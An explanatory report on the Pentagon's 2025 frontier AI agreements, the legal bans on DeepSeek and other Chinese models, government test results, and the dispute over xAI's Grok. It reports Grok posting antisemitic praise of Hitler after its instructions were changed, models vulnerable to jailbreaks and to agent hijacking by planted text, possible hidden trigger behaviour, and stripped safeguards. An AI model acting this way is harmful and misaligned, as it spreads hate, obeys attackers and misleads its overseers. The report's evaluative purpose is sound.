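# The Pentagon's 2025 frontier AI awards and the exclusion of Chinese models

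## What did the Pentagon buy from the four AI companies in July 2025?

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (DoD), or Pentagon, announced agreements with four American AI companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement. The Pentagon and Congress excluded certain Chinese AI models from military systems in separate decisions, some made before these agreements and some after.

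The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the four agreements. The Pentagon created the office in 2022 from several older AI units, and it provides expertise, services and infrastructure for AI projects across the armed services and defence agencies. In mid-2025, key posts at the CDAO were empty after the change of administration, and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) mentions rumours that the Pentagon might cut the office or merge it with others.

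The office wanted frontier AI. CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, a call for proposals from that spring, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system that performs near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code.

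After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the DoD set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO. The group studied generative AI for almost 18 months and, in December 2024, endorsed its use with extensive guardrails. Much of the appeal was in routine work. Defence staff work under masses of regulations, which a language model can summarise well enough in seconds, and the Army had even used one to draft acquisition documents. Distrust persisted because the models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and in autumn 2024 the Marine Corps told its people to distrust and verify every output.

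Cost is one likely reason the Pentagon bought such models instead of building them. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reports that OpenAI alone had $10 billion in annualised revenue and had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025. The Pentagon spends roughly a trillion dollars a year and could perhaps have paid for its own model. But reformers in Congress had long pressed it to buy more from commercial industry, especially in information technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued directives to do so.

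### The announcement and the sums

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced that the four companies would help it develop agentic workflows. In these workflows, an AI system uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with limited human direction. Breaking Defense gave the example of planning a holiday, where an ordinary chatbot can suggest an itinerary but an agent can also book the hotel with the traveller's credit card.

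Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, said the AI would be used in warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems, which together cover nearly all of the Pentagon's work. Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The closest thing to a specification is two lists, repeated in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, that the CDAO drew up in 2024 for another AI unit. The warfighting list includes command and control, operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed systems and information operations. The other list covers office work, including personnel, health care records, procurement and legal compliance. The CDAO did not disclose which of these the four companies would take on.

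In June an official from the CDAO, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that access to the companies' top talent was critical for building agentic workflows, and that the aim was to increase "Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". The office was already giving the combatant commands and the Joint Staff commercial language models through an Army platform, so chatbot access alone was not the purpose of the awards. The CDAO also stressed nationality, referring four times in a short announcement to US companies, US industry or US-based talent.

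Three of the four agreements were new. The Pentagon had already published OpenAI's in its daily list of contracts on 16 June, and the anonymous official said the next day that others would follow within weeks.

The Pentagon committed far less than the $800 million that many headlines treated as the price, which was the combined maximum of four awards capped at $200 million each. At signing, it obligated, or legally bound itself to pay, $1,999,998 to OpenAI. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, lists the same figure for Google in *HQ08832590013* and for Anthropic in *HQ08832590014*, both last updated in August 2025. xAI's name is missing from the series, but the next entry, *HQ08832590015*, is for a San Francisco firm called AIQ Phase LLC and has the same start date, terms and obligation, so it is apparently the xAI award. If so, the four obligations came to just under $8 million,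 or 1 percent of the maximum.

In June 2025, Breaking Defense was hopeful about the OpenAI deal. It contrasted the planned completion date of July 2026 with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which spread a huge headline figure over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. That contrast has since weakened. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that by the end of March 2026, the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the total obligated to OpenAI had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI through other contracts, which this entry would not cover.

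### Legal form and selection

All four awards were "prototype other transaction agreements", under which the Pentagon has a company develop and test a capability before deciding whether to buy it at scale. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these agreements as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts.

The Pentagon's award notices and Anthropic's statement both describe the awards as prototype agreements, so two trade reports that describe them differently are probably mistaken. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* calls them indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, a standard form for ordering goods or services as needed, and Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* describes the four firms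 as competing for task orders. Under a prototype agreement, the Pentagon was paying to find out what the models could do for it, with the possibility of buying more later. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project's structure could lead to a follow-on production agreement.

It is less clear how the CDAO chose the four companies. The award records list all four awards as competed through a "program solicitation". The obvious candidate is the CDAO's spring call for frontier AI, which fits by name, timing and office, though the July announcement does not mention it. From 1 May 2025, companies could send a five-minute video pitch to Tradewinds, the office's online marketplace, for general-use platforms, applications for specific missions, supporting tools, or specialised computing infrastructure. The CDAO would then make awards on a rolling basis.

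If that was the route, "competed" does not necessarily mean that the four companies beat named rivals in a single contest. The CDAO's overview of its buying methods describes the Tradewinds marketplace as a store of pitch videos that have already been through competition and are ready for award. However, a former Pentagon contracting official cited by the Office of Senator Warren (2025) recalled that other companies had been under consideration for months when the xAI contract "came out of nowhere".

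According to the call, the CDAO expected to award about $50 million across several contracts in the 2025 fiscal year. That budget would easily cover the $8 million in obligations, but not the $800 million in ceilings.

The text of the call did not limit the field to American firms. It defined a frontier model by performance alone, and a Chinese model could have met that definition. The CDAO did warn that winners might need a facility security clearance and that it might prefer products already running on government networks. Both conditions would have hindered a Chinese developer, though the second would also have hindered many American newcomers. The Pentagon's blocking of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 was a separate decision. On this evidence, the CDAO emphasized US companies when it presented the winners in July, but not in the entry rules published in spring.

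### What the contract papers contain

For a year the public knew little more than this. In September 2026 The Intercept, an American news site, published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, a report on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the site had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The report covers the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments.

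The government heavily redacted many of the released papers. Where later versions add items to the list of what the companies must deliver, it blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept had asked for executed documents only, but the Pentagon and OpenAI now say that a 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement included in the release was a draft. A government lawyer had first confirmed that version as final, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The dispute does not affect the terms that all four companies accepted in 2025.

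Under those terms the companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to give the Pentagon access to their best large language models. The CDAO had already announced both. A surprising amount of the rest concerns information and advice that the companies and the Pentagon were to give each other.

The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets drawn from its own uses of AI, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A stated purpose of the mission briefings was to inform what the companies develop and release. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, report on how their models perform, and forecast where the technology is heading. Under its agreement, Google would also brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries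 use AI, and run seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through a simulated crisis.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in military conflict, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon collaborate. That seems right. The published wording gives less support for her claim that engineers were working in lockstep with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The clause common to all four agreements refers to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Targeting could fall under those words or under the redactions, but The Intercept quotes no clause from 2025 that mentions it.

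### Who judges the risks

Another shared clause required "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict what dangers their own future products might pose. The Pentagon reasoned in the contracts that frontier labs have practice in such forecasting and a clear view of the next wave of models, so they can help the DoD avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks in advance.

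Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is skeptical of this. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tended to focus on risks that flatter the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf considers it a conflict of interest for firms to report on the dangers of their own products, and believes that where lives are at stake, it also takes decisions away from democratic control. Khlaaf wants independent assessment instead.

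Both positions can be right, because forecasting what models are coming is a different job from approving them for use. A lab knows what it is about to release and can tell the Pentagon more about next year's models than any outsider can. But a seller's word is weak evidence that a given model is fit for a military task. The clause as quoted asks only for forecasts. Khlaaf's worry matters if the Pentagon has no strong testing of its own to set beside them, and its answers about testing were poor. In the weeks after the July awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. An official replied that the DoD would assess opportunities and risks during the prototyping, and declined to elaborate.

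Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led one of the CDAO's predecessors, called the reply a missed opportunity because the official could have promised to work with the companies on testing and evaluation. He wanted to know whether the Pentagon had received the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Having them would let the government examine a model much more closely. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. Khlaaf added that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing, and that proper evaluation takes far longer than these awards had taken.

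### How the companies described their awards

Anthropic's announcement came closest to the contract papers. It described a two-year prototype agreement under which the company would build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on DoD data, exchange technical insights and performance data with the military, and contribute its risk forecasting. On forecasting, the announcement emphasized anticipating adversaries' uses of AI, whereas the contract clause is about risks from the frontier companies' own next models.

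In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025) offered the Pentagon Google's specialised AI chips, its Agentspace software for running agents, and its data centres in the continental United States, but did not mention the seminars or the briefings on adversaries. xAI (2025) used its announcement to launch a government product line built around Grok 4, then its newest model, with custom models for national security and engineers holding security clearances. It disclosed nothing about the Pentagon contract except the ceiling.

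OpenAI's description of its award differed most from the Pentagon's. OpenAI (2025) said the project would transform the Pentagon's administrative operations, giving as examples health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice of the same day put warfighting first. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the work would explore improvements to military operations, but that company policy forbade using its tools to develop or use weapons. The contracts' reference to autonomous systems does not flatly contradict that policy, since the term also covers driverless supply trucks. But the CDAO's list of warfighting uses had included weapons development and testing, and OpenAI's announcement did not explain how it would keep its military work separate from weapons work.

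## Which Chinese models are barred from the Pentagon, and on what evidence?

US law requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by one Chinese company, DeepSeek, or by firms tied to DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High Flyer. The Secretary of Defense can choose to extend the ban to other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Congress passed these rules in December 2025, almost a year after the Pentagon discovered staff using DeepSeek's chatbot at work.

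### The January 2025 block

In late January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot rose to the top of Apple's app rankings, and the company's statement that it had built the underlying model for less than $6 million upset markets around the world. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek's Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) reports that some Pentagon staff used the chatbot on their work computers, connecting to Chinese servers for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website late on Tuesday 28 January. A fuller version of the story, The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block*, reports that on Wednesday some staff saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still reach the chatbot.

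Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China and handles it under Chinese law, so whatever staff typed into the chatbot left American control. The Navy had already told its people the previous Friday not to use DeepSeek at all, citing possible security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use.

Blocking the website did not end all use of DeepSeek at the Pentagon. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without contacting the developer. Military personnel had been downloading DeepSeek code since autumn 2024, and security teams did not raise an alarm because the connection to China was not clear to them. Thousands of Pentagon staff were also using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised software platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers, according to its founder, Nicolas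 Chaillan.

Three Republican senators and one Democrat, led by Ted Budd of North Carolina, wrote to the Pentagon's acting chief information officer to ask for an explanation by 4 March 2025. Their letter, reproduced in *Budd Leads Bipartisan Inquiry Into Chinese DeepSeek on Pentagon Devices* (Office of Senator Ted Budd), asked how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether sensitive information could have leaked, and whether the app had been removed from every device. The senators suspected a wider problem, and also asked whether the Pentagon had carried out the recommendations of a 2023 report on its staff's use of mobile apps. None of their ten questions concerned DeepSeek models running on American servers.

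### What section 1532 requires

Congress went further in section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The section treats DeepSeek much more harshly than other Chinese developers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in the AGORA archive of AI legislation).

"Covered artificial intelligence" means any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, including any successor. It also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The Secretary had 30 days from enactment to require the removal of all such AI from Pentagon systems and devices. From the same deadline, contractors may not use it to perform Pentagon contracts, but they may still use it in their other business.

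The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for four purposes: scientific research; evaluation, training or testing needed for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations; and "mission critical functions". A waiver must come with whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk. Military operations and mission-critical functions make up much of what the Pentagon does, so how strict the ban is depends on how sparingly the Secretary grants waivers.

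A "covered artificial intelligence company" is a much wider class. It includes any provider of AI models or applications that is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is under such a country's unmitigated control or influence. It also includes any provider on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers tied to China's military. For these companies, Congress required only that the Secretary "consider" issuing guidance to remove AI that the Secretary judges a risk to national security. If the Secretary issues guidance, contractors must follow it too. Without that guidance, section 1532 does not bar these companies' models.

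Several professional summaries get this wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) both describe the section as prohibiting AI systems from all four countries. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, merges the two definitions into one. A contractor relying on these summaries would believe that every Chinese model is already banned from Pentagon work.

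The Pentagon does not appear to have published guidance against other Chinese developers, though it could have issued some internally. Its procurement rules do not provide such guidance either. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's additional name since September 2025) *Class Deviation* (2026) is a memo that changes those rules with immediate effect. The 29 June version (2026-O0025, Revision 1) lists the laws it implements, but neither that list nor the one in the next revision, from July, includes section 1532. Contractors must obey section 1532 anyway, because Congress addressed them directly, but contracting officers may lack a standard clause for enforcing it.

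### The list of Chinese military companies

The June memo implements older laws that rely on the 1260H list. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list from 134 companies to 188, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The additions included two large AI developers, Alibaba and Baidu. Baidu had already protested in February, when the government published a list that included it and then withdrew the list (*Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List*, 2026). Both companies called the June designation baseless.

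For years the listing mostly hurt a company's reputation. But since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew a contract with a listed company, and from June 2027 it may not buy such a company's products through intermediaries. It also may not contract with firms that share a lobbyist with a listed company. Alibaba sued, and on 5 July a federal court in California ordered a temporary waiver of the lobbying rule for the company. Contracting officers must still treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

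### Four cases

Under Section 1532, the Pentagon needs a waiver to use any AI that DeepSeek developed, whether or not data reaches China. The ban applies even if an office downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a server with no internet connection. Using DeepSeek through Ask Sage would now need a waiver too.

Alibaba's place on the 1260H list makes it a covered AI company, and it was probably one already as a Chinese firm, but section 1532 excludes its Qwen models only if the Secretary issues guidance against them. The contracting ban stops the Pentagon from buying services from Alibaba, but it is less clear whether it stops an office from downloading Qwen for free. The ban applies to contracts for "goods, services, or technology", and it is arguable whether accepting a free model's licence creates one.

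Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, also belongs to the wider class because it is based in Beijing. Without guidance, section 1532 does not prevent a Pentagon office or contractor from using Kimi, although a military service's own policy might. The Navy, for instance, already had guidance in early 2025 against using open-source AI for official work.

The text is unclear about whether the ban covers an American product built on DeepSeek. If the product contains DeepSeek's weights unchanged, the ban almost certainly applies, since AI developed by DeepSeek would be running on a Pentagon system. But an American company may have retrained the weights so heavily that it could call itself the developer. The retrained model might still count as a "successor", but the definition requires a successor to be "developed by" DeepSeek, which suggests it means new DeepSeek versions and not other companies'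 adaptations. Freshfields expects disputes about how far the word extends and warns that contractors who wrongly certify compliance could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes false statements made to obtain government money. A careful contractor would therefore avoid products built on DeepSeek.

Buyers may not know that a product is built on a Chinese model. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its Cursor coding software on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

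### The bans outside the Pentagon

A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 but published only on 20 October, requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it applies to American products built with DeepSeek too. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception in writing with a "compelling justification".

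The order does not bind the Pentagon. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the 2018 law behind the order has Homeland Security issue orders for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

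Section 6604 of the 2026 defence act, which covers intelligence agencies, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. That wording, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, is narrower than section 1532's because it names an application rather than all AI that DeepSeek developed, so downloaded weights might fall outside it. As a result, a heavily retrained American version of DeepSeek is barred from the Department of Agriculture without an exception, but lawyers could argue that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency may use it.

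Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, objected to the Homeland Security order, saying China opposes "overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). Despite the headline, DeepSeek had not commented.

### Which risks remain offline

Most of Homeland Security's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. The department wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure, and that prompts from government staff could yield intelligence. It also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are good reasons to block the website and the app, and they justify what the Pentagon did in January 2025.

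They are poor reasons to ban downloaded weights, because a model on an isolated American server sends nothing to China. Even the House committees that want a much broader ban accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Hidden behaviour is a harder problem, because a developer could train a model to act normally in tests and badly in particular circumstances, and cutting the internet connection would not remove the training. Homeland Security described only a possibility, writing that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The best evidence so far comes from independent researchers, cited by the House committees, who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically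 sensitive topics. This does not prove sabotage, since training a model to avoid forbidden subjects could plausibly impair its other work by accident. But the effect matters to the military whatever the cause, because a defence programmer may well mention a sensitive topic such as Taiwan in a prompt.

### What government testers found

The most systematic evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American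 models. They were also far more vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user's prompts bypass a model's safeguards, and to hijacking, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or email take over an AI agent.

The hijacking finding matters most for the Pentagon because it was paying for agents. An attacker who can plant text where a military agent will read it does not need the developer's help to hijack the agent. An isolated network reduces this danger but does not eliminate it. Jailbreaking is mainly a danger when people outside the Pentagon use a model, and removing DeepSeek from Pentagon computers does not stop a criminal from downloading it.

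NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also concluded that DeepSeek lagged on cost. But CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4, in April 2026 and found it cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models overall.

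The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, NIST gives DeepSeek 74 percent and GPT-5.5 81 percent. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept from developers, they scored 44 and 78. Public benchmarks made DeepSeek look closer to the frontier than it was. The small American model GPT-5.4 mini dropped by about as much, from 73 to 41, so the drop is not unique to Chinese models.

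Later tests make it harder to generalise from DeepSeek to other Chinese models. In 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. CAISI rated its overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. NIST describes GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed. The model would help with developing cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. NIST reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 later outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests of cyberattack ability.

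Users who run an open-weight model themselves can strip out its safeguards, whichever country it comes from. In one assessment that the House committees cite, Zhipu's newest model refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests before its safeguards were removed and between 3 and 6 percent afterward. Removing them cost an estimated $4,400.

### The House committees' case for a wider ban

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading online repository. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen for a customer assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

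The chairmen's main fear is dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee's foreword to the report compares Chinese AI with the cheap Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that American carriers bought despite official warnings in 2012, and that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly apt, because downloaded weights keep working even if the developer withdraws or China restricts exports, as Beijing proposed in October 2026 for certain advanced models. But users would then be unable to get newer versions, and switching to another model takes work. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once.

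The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. They rely on a September 2026 advisory from US security agencies, which found that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models to train their own. This is a reason to deny the companies business, but it does not show that their models are unsafe to run.

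The committees make 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, which would help with cases like Anysphere's. For the Pentagon, a general bar would replace the Secretary's discretion over Qwen and Kimi with a fixed rule.

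### The case against a ban by origin

Much of the argument against the committees comes from their own findings. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, and they concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A ban imposed before better American models exist would leave some users with worse tools.

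Open weights also have a security advantage. The Pentagon can run such a model on a network it controls, study its internals and retrain it, and the developer can't see how it is used or change it. The Pentagon cannot do all of this with a closed American model such as Anthropic's, because the developer keeps the weights. An opponent of the ban would therefore judge each model by tests and by how the Pentagon plans to use it. A rule based on nationality does not account for test results such as GLM-5.2's apparent resistance to hijacking.

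The argument is persuasive for a company summarising customer complaints but weaker for the Pentagon, which can afford American frontier models and had agreements with four of their makers. Tests can reveal ordinary flaws, but no one can yet be confident of finding a trigger that a developer has hidden, and a mistake in a weapons programme does far more harm than one in a food delivery app. Chinese military tenders call for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, so American forces have good reason to study these models, but they can do so under section 1532's waivers without using them routinely.

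Such caution would justify keeping Chinese models out of sensitive military systems, but it does not explain why section 1532 removes DeepSeek automatically and leaves the decision on Qwen, Kimi and GLM to the Secretary. All of them come from developers under the same Chinese laws, and some have overtaken DeepSeek. Section 1533 of the same act creates a Pentagon team, led by the head of the CDAO, to set standards for testing AI models and documenting how developers built them. Those standards could cover American products that contain Chinese models, which section 1532 may miss.

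## Why was the award to xAI contested?

The CDAO announced xAI's award on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social media platform. The posts set off the protests, but critics soon had other complaints. Musk had spent the first months of the year as a White House adviser with access to government data, and a former CDAO employee said the office had still not held talks with xAI in March. Objections increased in 2026, when the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok to be used in its classified systems.

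### The posts and xAI's explanation

xAI launched Grok in late 2023 as a less filtered rival to chatbots like ChatGPT. On X it has its own account, which replies in public when users mention it. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed the chatbot's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Musk said Grok had improved significantly.

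On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and attacked people for having Jewish surnames. It also recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts, according to Senator Warren's office. xAI removed the posts and released a new model, Grok 4, the next day.

Late on Friday 11 July, the Grok team apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The team blamed outdated code in an update that was active for 16 hours, saying it had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The team also said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The following Monday, xAI announced the Pentagon award and said every federal agency could now buy its products, according to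 AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025).

A chatbot's answer depends on both the trained model and the text that the surrounding software supplies, which on X includes standing instructions and earlier posts in the conversation. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. In the explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three passages in the instructions. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. If a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to join in when it should have refused.

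xAI's explanation is plausible, because language models readily imitate the style of the text they are given. But xAI was investigating its own product, and its account makes the incident sound more accidental than it was. Days earlier, the company had deliberately told Grok to be politically incorrect, which encouraged the same behavior as the outdated code.

### What the fault implies for a government version

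If xAI was right about the cause, Grok's posts praising Hitler are weak evidence about how it would behave at the Pentagon. A government version would have its own instructions and would not need to read threads on X, so it would be unlikely to produce similar content when asked to do something like summarise a logistics plan.

The update changed Grok's instructions, but the model was also partly at fault, because one with firmer training against such material would have resisted. A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, later found a similar weakness. In a report quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the team concluded that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Grok's safety therefore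 depends heavily on the instructions and filters around it, which the Pentagon would have to build or check.

Military users would also give Grok text written by strangers, such as captured documents or foreign news. A model that adopts the attitude of its source text could slant a summary in ways that are harder to notice than a Nazi slogan.

Another worry is whether xAI, or Musk personally, could change the government chatbot's instructions without the Pentagon's approval, since a few lines of text had transformed the public version within a day. Grok 4 gave some reason for this worry because it had checked Musk's views before answering a question, according to an Associated Press report cited by CBS News, and xAI was building its government products around that model.

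### Senator Warren's letter

Before the awards, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had urged Hegseth to keep AI contracting competitive in a letter reported on 28 May 2025 (Senator Warren's office, 2025). She asked how the Pentagon would avoid depending on one contractor and stop companies from illegally training commercial models on government data.

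Taylor and Ulmer reported for Reuters that that letter did not mention Grok or its competitors. But the week before, Reuters had reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Musk led, was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data. Hegseth had also met Musk and members of the xAI team at the Pentagon on 21 May.

On 10 September Warren wrote to Hegseth specifically about xAI, calling its contract "uniquely troubling". Warren's first argument was that Grok is unreliable and offensive. Warren accepted that all generative AI makes mistakes, but said Grok was unusual because Musk had asked X users to help train it and they had responded with conspiracy theories and disinformation. Warren warned that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon’s Use of Musk’s Grok AI*. The evidence for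 this argument is strong for the public chatbot, but Warren had no test of the government version to cite.

Warren also feared that xAI would gain access to sensitive data. She saw no sign that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect national security data, or data about his competitors, and use it for other purposes. That advantage could later make it hard for the Pentagon to switch suppliers. She was voicing a suspicion about a contract the public had not seen. Papers released a year later show that the Pentagon could give test datasets to all four companies, so her question was fair, but it applied equally to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

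The third argument concerned Musk's time in government. As a special government employee, a temporary status for outside advisers, Musk had access to contracting, national security and personnel data. Warren wrote that the circumstances "raise questions about whether" Musk had received undue consideration. Musk's government role and the May meeting are documented, but Warren offered no direct evidence for the allegation that he used either to win the award.

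Musk's standing with the administration was also less secure than the allegation suggests. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Musk and President Trump fell out publicly in June 2025, and that Trump threatened to cancel all government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk still had allies, however. Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had gone to work for xAI.

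Warren gave the Pentagon until 24 September to answer. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether the contract had gone through a "DOGE review". She also asked what work xAI would do, how that work differed from the other three companies', how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would be accountable if it failed.

### Was xAI a late addition?

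Finally, Warren argued that the selection looked irregular. She relied on press accounts describing xAI as a "late-in-the-game addition", as quoted in Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. The original report was an NBC News article of 22 July 2025 by David Ingram and Ben Goggin.

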